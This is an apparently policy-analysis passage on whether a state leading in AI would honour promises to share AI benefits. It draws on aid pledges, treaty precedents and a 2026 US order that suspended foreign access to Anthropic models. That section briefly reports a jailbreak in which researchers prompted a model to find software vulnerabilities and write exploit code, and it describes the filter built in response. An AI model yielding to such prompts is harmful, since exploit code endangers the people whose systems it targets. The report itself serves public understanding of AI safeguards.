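In June 2024 the Biden administration pledged at least $1.58 billion for 2026 to 2030 to Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for children in poor countries. Almost all the money would fall due under a later president. Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and that June his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Gavi's donors that the United States would give no more until the alliance had earned back public trust. Although Biden had made the pledge sincerely, Gavi had no claim against the American government.

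Gavi's loss was part of a much larger cut in American foreign aid. On his first day in office Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid. By March his administration had cancelled more than 80% of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July Congress took back about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved. Truthout's *Trump's Cuts to USAID May Wipe Out Nearly a Tenth* describes how Biden had raised American climate aid roughly sevenfold, to $11 billion a year. The freeze put most of that money in doubt within weeks.

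American aid fell by 56.9% in 2025, the largest cut by any donor in any year on record. It accounted for three-quarters of a 23.1% fall in aid from all the main donors. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut their aid, the first time that all five of the largest donors had done so in the same year. A type shift can happen without a change of party in government. In Britain, Labour, which won the 2024 election, had said it wanted to return aid to 0.7% of national income when the public finances allowed. In February 2025 the Labour government announced that it would instead reduce aid to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence.

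The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) reports that aid fell more in 2025 than the OECD had projected a year earlier, even though it asks donors directly about their plans. The OECD now expects aid to fall a further 6.9% in 2026, to $152 billion, or 0.23% of donors' income, and to reach 0.21% by 2028. Eleven of the 34 donors did not answer the latest survey, and even fewer answers cover later years.

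Recipients that built their services around the money suffer most when it is cut. Malawi pays for about 60% of its health spending from foreign sources, and the OECD projects that direct health aid from donor governments to the country will fall by half between 2024 and 2026. Malawi can approach several donors, but a country relying on AI money would have only two leading states to ask, or perhaps one.

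### What predicts whether donors pay

Weaker growth after the 2008 financial crisis accounted for only a little over $1 billion of the $19 billion shortfall on the Gleneagles pledge. An OECD official told VOA, the American broadcaster, that there had "simply not been the political will" to budget the money, though this adds little to the fact that donors did not budget it.

More recent figures also show that aid doesn't always follow growth from one year to the next. In 2020 donors' economies shrank by 4.1% but their aid grew by 4.0%. In 2025 their economies grew by 1.7% but they made the largest aid cut on record. The OECD projects that aid will fall by 9.9% by 2028, though it calculates that aid would rise by 4.4% if donors held it at its 2025 share of their income.

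Statistical studies of longer periods do find that aid falls in hard times, mainly because of the strain on public finances. The economists Hai-Anh Dang, Stephen Knack and Halsey Rogers compared 24 donors from 1977 to 2010 and found that aid fell substantially after a banking crisis, by more than the loss of income could explain, and took years to recover. They also found that donors generally gave more as they grew richer. Both findings concern how much donors gave, not whether they kept particular promises.

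This gives some support to the hope that a leading state will give more as AI makes it richer, but less support to the idea that it will pay in any particular year. A government with a growing AI income may also have growing debts, a rival to keep up with, or workers who have lost their jobs.

### Pledges that donors kept

The Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War, was the most successful case, and it shows that a programme can survive yearly votes on its funding. In 1947 President Truman asked for $17 billion over four years. Congress would not commit to the whole sum in advance, but it voted money each year and provided about $13 billion in all, a little over 1% of American national income a year.

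Congress had its own reasons to keep funding the Marshall Plan. Members feared that communist parties would win power in France and Italy, and European governments spent much of the money on American goods. The plan was also short enough that Truman was president throughout. Even a change of party might not have ended it, because Republican leaders in the Senate had helped write the law.

PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad, is a better test of the type shift problem because it lasted much longer. George W. Bush proposed it in 2003, asking for $15 billion over five years. Congress provided more than that and kept renewing the programme under Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden. Its supporters included evangelical churches and conservative Republicans as well as public health experts. They could cite an easily understood result, the number of people alive because of the drugs.

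That support had weakened before 2025. Congress's last renewal covered only one year, and the freeze of January 2025 disrupted treatment. But when the administration asked Congress that summer to take back $400 million from PEPFAR, Republican senators had the request removed from the bill. PEPFAR's supporters could not prevent the damage, but the programme fared better than most other parts of American aid.

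The donors that give 0.7% of their income have done so for decades, through many changes of government. Sweden increased its aid by 9.6% in 2025, but it now gives 0.85% of its income, down from 1.02% around 2011, and the Netherlands has dropped below 0.7%. A country can also keep a promise about its total aid while changing who gets it. In its review of Sweden's aid, the OECD (2026) praises the country's long-term approach but asks it to make its support for partner countries more predictable.

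In each of these cases, aid had support inside the donor country that did not belong to one party. American exporters and anti-communists wanted the Marshall Plan, churches wanted PEPFAR, and in Scandinavia generous aid became part of how the main parties saw their country. Where such support exists, a new government faces opposition at home if it stops the aid. Recipients can encourage this support, for example by buying from the donor or making results easy to see, but they can't create it alone.

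None of the cases involved very large sums either. The most generous of these donors have given around 1% of national income. If a tenth of the leader's national income came from AI, a promise to share 5% of those earnings would cost 0.5% of national income, a share that several countries have given for decades. If half of national income came from AI, the same promise would cost 2.5%, far more than any of these donors has kept up. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave more than 2.5% for some years after oil prices rose in 1973, so a government with a windfall can be that generous, at least for a time.

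### The claims of the leader's own citizens

People in the leading state may come to see the AI windfall as theirs, especially if AI has taken their jobs. Pledges of AI money would then face a rival claim that ordinary aid rarely does. Two proposals for sharing this money were mainly for Americans. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which would use contributions from AI companies to pay for training and infrastructure in the United States. In April 2026 OpenAI, which promises in its charter to benefit all of humanity, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

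Suppose a fund of this kind had $1 trillion to distribute in a year and the United States had promised 5% of it to other countries. That $50 billion would be well above the $29 billion the United States gave in total aid in 2025. It would provide about $71 each for the nearly 700 million people whom Dennis and colleagues count as living in extreme poverty, or about $147 each for some 340 million Americans. The $71 would be worth far more to the people receiving it, but only the Americans can vote in US elections, and a candidate could offer them the $147 instead.

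This conflict would be sharper over a dividend than over ordinary aid. Few voters know how much their country spends on aid, and cutting it does not visibly raise anyone's income. If citizens received a yearly cheque from the same fund that paid foreigners, they could work out how much the promise cost them.

A leader might still keep the promise if voters punished politicians for breaking their word, which political scientists call an audience cost. Most experiments on audience costs concern threats. In the best known, Michael Tomz found that Americans think less of a president who threatens to use force and then backs down. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make reassuring promises credible too, but they doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United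 States seemed to gain from the breach.

A broken promise to Kenya might anger voters more than one to China, since few Americans regard Kenya as an enemy, but it would also get less attention. Voters in an election also have taxes and jobs to weigh against a broken promise, unlike people answering a survey about that promise alone. When Britain's government announced its cut to 0.5%, it broke a promise from its election manifesto of the year before, and polls found that most voters supported the cut. The recipients of AI money would be safer if some voters had their own reasons for wanting the payments to continue, as PEPFAR's supporters in the churches did.

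## Treaties that require rich states to share

Gavi could not sue the United States over its broken pledge. A treaty legally binds a state to do what it promised, and the obligation passes to a new government until the state formally withdraws. In principle, a treaty therefore helps with the type shift problem.

A treaty promising to share AI money would not by itself secure payment from the United States, because under the American constitution only Congress can release money from the Treasury, and it would still have to vote on the payments. Members of the United Nations already owe yearly dues by treaty, and a member two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion. When it came close to losing its vote, Congress agreed to pay much of the debt, with conditions attached. The legal duty had not been enough on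 its own, but a fixed sum and the threat of a penalty eventually led Congress to pay a good part of what was owed.

Few treaties that require sharing set a fixed sum or a penalty. Those that have been weak were usually weak because the duty was vague, no one could judge whether states had met it, or the state that mattered most had not joined.

### The seabed, and the state that stayed out

In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, most governments agreed that the minerals of the deep ocean floor are "the common heritage of mankind". This is probably the closest precedent for a treaty on AI profits, because governments were dividing the income of an industry that did not yet exist and that only a few rich countries had the technology to start.

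Under the original terms, a mining company had to survey an area large enough for two mines and leave half of it to the International Seabed Authority, a new body, for use by developing countries or the Authority's own mining firm. The company had to sell its technology to that firm if the firm could not buy an equivalent on the open market. It also had to pay the Authority either 5% of the metal's market value for ten years and 12% after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits. An international tribunal would hear disputes, and the Authority could fine a miner or end its contract.

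Ronald Reagan's government refused to sign the treaty, chiefly because of these terms. To win over the United States and other industrial countries, governments rewrote the terms in 1994. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the rich members' duty to finance the Authority's firm, postponed setting the rates of payment, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on it, and Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations* cites concerns about the seabed rules as part of the reason. Developing countries had given up much of what the treaty offered them, but the United States, the state they most wanted to bind, was still free to mine without paying.

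Congress had passed its own seabed mining act in 1980, expecting the United States to join the convention eventually. The act taxed seabed metal at 0.75% of its value to pay for sharing under a future treaty, but the tax lapsed in 1990, before anyone had mined anything. Suppose a company now mined $1 billion of metal a year. Under the 1982 terms, it would have owed the Authority $50 million a year at first and $120 million a year later. Under the lapsed American tax, it would have owed $7.5 million a year, and with an American permit today it would owe other countries nothing.

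In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under the 1980 act. He also asked them to study whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. The United States might therefore still share some benefits, but it would choose the terms and could change them.

The US ocean agency, NOAA, may soon issue its first seabed mining permit. In January 2026 it issued a rule combining its reviews of exploration licences and mining permits (NOAA, *Deep seabed mining*). In April it found an application from The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, fully compliant (Ocean Mining Intel, *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery*). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Conservation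 groups have sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without publishing the documents behind it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Other firms are following, and the areas that companies have claimed through the American route now rival those licensed by the Authority in size (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*).

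The Metals Company first worked within the treaty, exploring the Pacific seabed under licences that the Authority had issued through Nauru and Tonga. GEO365 notes that these licences do not allow commercial production. After a long wait for the Authority's mining rules, the company applied to a country that had never accepted them. A sharing duty that binds only some countries gives companies a reason to operate from countries it does not bind.

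The American government has broken no promise here because it never made one, and it regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The Authority has no mining revenue to share mainly because of its own members. They have issued 31 exploration contracts but have never agreed on rules for mining, and more than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters until they know more about the environmental risks (Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026)). The members put the rules off again in July 2026 (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). Nobody has yet made a profit from seabed mining, so poor countries have received no share four decades after the convention.

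### A duty to provide incentives

The TRIPS agreement sets minimum rules on patents and copyright for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage the transfer of technology to the least developed members. Trade ministers confirmed in 2001 that this was mandatory, and since 2003 developed countries have had to report on it every year.

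A government can meet the duty even if no technology is transferred, because it only has to offer companies an incentive, which they are free to ignore. Suerie Moon, a scholar of global health policy, read the reports filed between 1999 and 2007 and found that some governments reported irregularly or not at all. She also found that fewer than a third of the programmes they listed specifically targeted the least developed members, and that other programmes were ordinary aid or training that had little to do with technology transfer. The least developed countries have complained about this for years and have asked for a clear definition of what counts towards the duty.

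Rich countries reply that private firms own the technology and cannot be ordered to hand it over, and that a tax break is of little use to a firm that sees no customers or engineers in the country concerned. These arguments have some merit, but the governments knew that private firms owned the technology when they signed.

Unlike most sharing promises, Article 66.2 can be the basis of a case at the WTO, but no country has brought one. The country would have to prove that a rich state offered no real incentives, and one modest scheme might be enough of a defence. Winning might not help much either. After the United States lost a case to Antigua and Barbuda about online gambling, WTO arbitrators decided in 2007 that Antigua and Barbuda could ask to suspend up to $21 million a year of American intellectual property rights. WTO members did not authorise the suspension until 2013, and the two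 countries have still not settled the dispute. In the earlier example, where other countries could impose losses of 8 a year on the leader, a judgment would raise that figure only if it let them impose losses they could not impose before.

The poorest countries got more from another part of the same agreement, which exempts them from most TRIPS rules. The exemption has been extended several times and now runs until 2034. Bangladesh has used it to make and export cheap copies of medicines that are under patent elsewhere, which required nothing from foreign governments except that they not object. An AI agreement could likewise let poorer countries copy, adapt or train on certain models without paying, which would be easier to rely on than a duty to encourage companies to help. But this permission would be no use for a model whose weights the company keeps to itself.

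### Nuclear help, with and without a treaty

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the kind of bargain that some people propose for AI. Most members gave up nuclear weapons, and in return all members agreed under Article IV to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, with due consideration for developing countries.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make bombs, but nobody inspects whether suppliers have shared enough peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty's members discuss sharing at conferences every five years, where they decide by consensus, so a supplier can block any finding against itself. The agency also runs a technical cooperation programme in fields such as cancer treatment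 and crop breeding, but much of the programme's money comes from voluntary contributions. For decades, developing countries have asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". They also object to the export controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, as a limit on their rights under the treaty.

States did receive much nuclear help, some of it long before the treaty. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, under which the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. The Soviet Union, Canada and France ran their own programmes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counted more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000, and found that suppliers mostly used this help to strengthen their allies and build ties with their enemies' enemies.

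That pattern makes it hard to credit Article IV with the nuclear help that countries received. India received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, never joined the NPT, and used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on selling to countries without full inspections, because the United States wanted India as a partner. NPT members could see that a country that had kept its nuclear weapons was getting trade they had been promised for forgoing them.

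India's test is also the best argument for withholding some technology. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow later found a similar link for some of the atomic agency's assistance. Other researchers doubt that the danger is so general. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. On either view, the type of help matters, because a radiotherapy machine is much safer to share than a plant that separates plutonium. The United States has also spent decades retrieving bomb-grade uranium that it once exported as reactor fuel.

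Article V of the treaty also contains a largely forgotten promise that countries without nuclear weapons would share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and releasing natural gas. Those hopes were not realized, so there were no benefits to share. Countries that accept restrictions in return for a share of future technology also bear the risk that the technology will be less useful than expected.

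### An almost empty fund for genetic data

Scientists post genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes in free databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. In 2024, at a UN biodiversity summit in Colombia, governments created the Cali Fund and asked these companies to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue in return. At least half of the money is to support indigenous peoples and local communities.

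The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, about 20 months after its launch, it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three small firms: Prozomix ($5,000), E-BIOM ($1,085) and TierraViva AI ($1,000).

Payment is voluntary. Governments are invited to adopt laws or incentives, but a policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that none had passed such a law or was discussing one. A company with $100 million in profit would give away $1 million while its competitors gave nothing. Firms also worry about paying twice, because a country might not accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment. The drug industry's federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken assumptions about how companies discover medicines.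 Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure, since governments could still give companies reasons to pay.

The next summit was held in Armenia in October 2026. A draft decision from its president, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the rates "indicative" and have a working group report to the following summit, which Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) says will take place in 2028. The draft would also let the fund's committee pay money out before then, but only once the fund reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the pace so far.

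The United States, home to many of the largest biotechnology companies, has never ratified the underlying biodiversity convention. Even a binding version of the fund would not require the US government to collect from these companies, although other countries could still charge them on local sales.

### Vaccine contracts signed before the pandemic

A stronger arrangement exists for influenza. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Its government expected the vaccine to be too expensive or too scarce for Indonesians in a pandemic. Four years of negotiation led to the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011.

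Companies sign binding contracts under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, although the framework itself is not a treaty. A vaccine maker that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses from the WHO's laboratory network chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving at least 10% for sale at affordable prices. The contracts provide for arbitration. Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year towards its costs and towards preparedness in poorer countries.

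Flu vaccine manufacturers pay every year because they will keep needing the network and because each firm knows that its competitors are being asked to pay too.

The promise to supply vaccines is harder to assess, because there has been no flu pandemic since companies began signing. The contracts cover hundreds of millions of doses, but a company cannot ship doses that its government keeps at home. During the 2009 flu pandemic, Australia's government made the manufacturer CSL meet Australian needs before it exported vaccine to the United States, and India's export ban later did much to disrupt COVAX. Companies may also have less need to sign contracts as technology improves, because they can increasingly design a vaccine from a published genetic sequence, which the framework does not treat as a sample that requires a contract.

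Governments want to extend the idea to other diseases through the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Under it, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO in a pandemic, with at least half of that donated. The agreement cannot take effect without an annex setting out the details, which is still unfinished. In May 2026 governments extended the talks on the annex by a year.

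*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival African and European models that both include binding contracts but differ over how much to fix in advance. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The alternative is to agree on minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate with each manufacturer. A standard contract protects recipients from a weak deal later. Individual contracts may attract more companies, but the WHO would have to negotiate them with firms that are free to refuse. Talks in September 2026 were calm but ended without consensus (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). After another round in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

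Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that negotiators are wrong to rely on access to pathogens as leverage, because companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, and it may be impossible to prove which sample led to which product. He proposes enforcing sharing when a company applies for permission to sell its product, because governments reliably control that step. This would work best for countries with large markets. A manufacturer might not apply in a small one unless many countries imposed the same condition together.

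### What an AI treaty would inherit

| Arrangement | What is owed | Who judges, and what default costs | What has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed convention | A share of mining revenue | A tribunal; a miner can lose its contract | Nothing, as nobody mines commercially yet |
| TRIPS Article 66.2 | Incentives for companies | WTO panels; trade sanctions, never tried | Reports, and some training and aid |
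| NPT Article IV | The "fullest possible exchange" | No judge; no set penalty | A lot, mostly where it suited suppliers |
| Cali Fund | Nothing binding | No judge; no penalty | $7,085 |
| WHO flu contracts | Part of output, plus yearly payments | Arbitrators; a claim for breach | About $28 million a year; doses untested |

An AI treaty would have a worse membership problem than the seabed treaty did, because only two states lead in AI. If either stayed out, its companies would owe nothing, and other companies would have a reason to move there. Recipient states might again have to soften the terms to attract it. The experience of 1994 suggests that they should make any concession conditional on ratification, so that the original terms return if the leading state signs but does not ratify.

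Governments would also be tempted to promise only to "encourage" AI companies to share, since the companies own the models. Private ownership is a weaker excuse for AI than it was for patents in general, because the American government already decides which countries may buy its companies' best chips and so has some power to direct what they supply abroad. A treaty could instead specify a number of computing hours, or access to each new model within 30 days of its release at home. Recipients could check whether a state had kept either promise, but nobody could determine whether it had encouraged its companies enough.

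An AI deal could easily repeat the NPT's one-sided inspections. If other states accepted safety rules in exchange for benefits, the leading state would insist on monitoring their chips and data centres before it shared anything. Those states would need equally good information about the leading state, such as which models it was holding back and how much its AI companies earned, and they would have to ask for it before they accepted inspections.

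Leaving is easy under most of these treaties. A state can quit the NPT with three months' notice, the WTO with six months' and the seabed convention with a year's. In the earlier example, a leader with an income of 1,000 gains 42 a year by defaulting. If the treaty required a year's notice, the leader could lawfully stop sharing after a year. A longer notice period would delay this, but the leader might not respect it. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress made full payment of dues a condition of leaving, but the country left in January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid.

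The flu contracts avoid some of these problems, because companies sign them directly and have a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the WHO. Non-leading states could seek similar contracts with AI companies before the largest profits arrive. Indonesia prompted the flu negotiations by withholding virus samples that companies wanted. A country seeking an AI contract would have to find something that AI companies need as much and could not easily get from its neighbours.

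## Access to AI that the leading state can cut off

The flu vaccine contracts work only if governments let the doses leave, and a contract with an AI company likewise works only if the company's government allows foreign access. A government can also cut off access to AI much faster than a supply of vaccines, because most customers never receive a copy of the model.

### Four places to stop access

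Suppose a clinic in Nairobi uses an American model to summarise patients' records. The clinic's software sends the text over the internet, along with a key that identifies the account paying for the service. The AI company's server checks the key, passes the text to chips that hold the model weights, and returns a summary. To cut the clinic off, the company only has to stop accepting the key.

The clinic may have no contract with the AI company. It may have bought its software from a Kenyan firm that rents computing power from an American cloud company, which resells the model. Any of these firms could end the service, and the American government can order the American ones to do so.

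| Point of control | Who can close it | What the other country loses |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence for chips | The exporting government | New chips; those already delivered keep working |
| Cloud account | The cloud company, or a government with power over it | Rented computing power and stored data, at once |
| Connection to the model | The AI company, a reseller, or their governments | Answers from the model, at once |
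| Release of the model | The AI company or its government | A model it never had and may not know about |

Closing an account cuts off access immediately, whereas refusing a chip licence does damage over years, as old chips wear out or become too slow to compete. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara that India had not adopted. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

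### The order of 12 June 2026

The clearest test so far of access to a model involved Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against uses such as hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run hospitals, power grids and water supplies, had received access to Mythos before the order.

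On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose export controls on one company's product without first writing a general rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

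Anthropic could not block only the users the order covered, because neither an account nor a user's location establishes citizenship. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government to be worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the government had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts.

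Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more details at the end of the month. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the code. If these results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could have got it from a Chinese supplier. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials had been hearing for months that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws that hackers could use, and they may have wanted time to check.

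The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on extending access to partners in other countries.

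By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the American government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

### How other governments reacted

Canada is one of the United States' closest allies, and its government had received access to Mythos earlier in June (Rieger (2026), *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*), but the order made no exception for Canadians. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not learn the lesson and diversify (Gillies (2026), *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*).

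The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that US export controls on Anthropic's models should not discriminate against partners (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

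The order also overshadowed the G7 summit in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American admission that the most advanced models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the order began an era in which the United States would use its AI as a weapon against traditional allies.

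Even so, the allies kept working with America. At the same summit, they and Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left, techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported. In late June the EU and several European governments also joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". Kenya, which attended the summit as a guest, has much less to offer a supply-chain alliance than the Netherlands or Japan.

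### A brief security measure, or access at the government's discretion?

The episode can look reassuring. Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, so few customers can have built much around it. It was gone for less than three weeks, and customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The government named a specific worry, the company dealt with it, and access returned for users everywhere.

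The order can also look alarming, because it arrived without notice on a Friday evening, gave no detailed reasons and treated Canadians the same as Russians. Some of the exceptions were arbitrary from a foreign customer's point of view. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to an older preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

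If the government changed its mind to protect American sales, a foreign customer can expect the same pressure to work again. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable and to strengthen American leadership in AI (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This could describe a security review, a commercial motive or both. Shortly before the order ended, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials.

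American customers may have mattered more than foreign ones. Because Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, the order took Fable away from American firms as well, and they had reason to complain to their own government. If the company had been able to check, Americans would have kept Fable and most of the complaints would have come from abroad. The handling of Mythos supports this suspicion, because the government started with American customers as soon as it could approve customers by name.

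Companies now have a reason to get better at distinguishing users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which users are foreign nationals, including people who reach a model indirectly through a sales tool or an automated agent. Such checks would let Anthropic keep serving Americans through another order like June's, but they would also make it easier for the government to cut off everyone else.

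Events since June favour the more alarming reading. OpenAI temporarily limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers, at the administration's request (ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026)). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice companies used to make themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases. By September, companies were competing to join a government list of "trusted partners" with early access, although The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that people outside the administration were confused about the list.

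Britain had a similar experience that autumn. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

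In both cases the government relented within weeks, which is somewhat reassuring for a country that mainly wants to buy a good chatbot. But the security worries that prompted the June order were probably sincere, and they will return with every more capable model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the order as part of a broader shift towards treating access to AI as a matter of national security. A non-leading state can reasonably expect to keep access to ordinary models most of the time, but it has little basis for counting on the newest and strongest ones, because nothing obliges the American government to give notice, hear objections or treat allies better than other countries.

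### Companies' wish for customers

An optimist could answer that nobody needs to promise access, because American companies want to sell it. Macron made a version of this argument when he warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched access off like a light. Customers who fear another cut-off may go to a Chinese supplier and not come back.

The American government also wants American companies to sell AI abroad. From 1 April 2026, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited companies to propose packages of chips, data storage, models and applications to sell to allies and partners. Companies had 90 days to respond, and within that period the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners.

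Commercial pressure has loosened export controls before, even on sales to a rival. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, and its chief executive lobbied hard against the restriction. In July the government agreed to grant licences, and it later asked for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

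Nvidia had sold about $17 billion of goods in China the year before, though, and few markets are worth that much lobbying. An AI company would presumably complain far less about losing its customers in Malawi. It would also not defy an order to cut them off, since an American executive who deliberately breaks export law can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company that wants to keep a customer can only try to persuade its government, which takes time.

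The argument is weakest for the access that benefit sharing is meant to provide. A company wants to keep customers who pay more than they cost to serve. If it has promised free or heavily discounted access to a poor country, it may lose money on every request, which would give it a commercial reason to stop. Free users can still be worth serving if they see advertisements or may pay later, but this is more likely in Brazil than in Burundi.

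A shortage of chips adds to the problem even when customers pay. A company that cannot meet demand for a new model makes more money by serving a New York bank than a Nairobi clinic, so the clinic may have to use an older model. Once the clinic has organised its records around one supplier, that supplier can raise the price.

Commercial interest is a reasonably good guarantee that countries with large markets can buy access to ordinary models, but it is a poor guarantee for the countries that most need a promise of access.

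### Chips and the tier list

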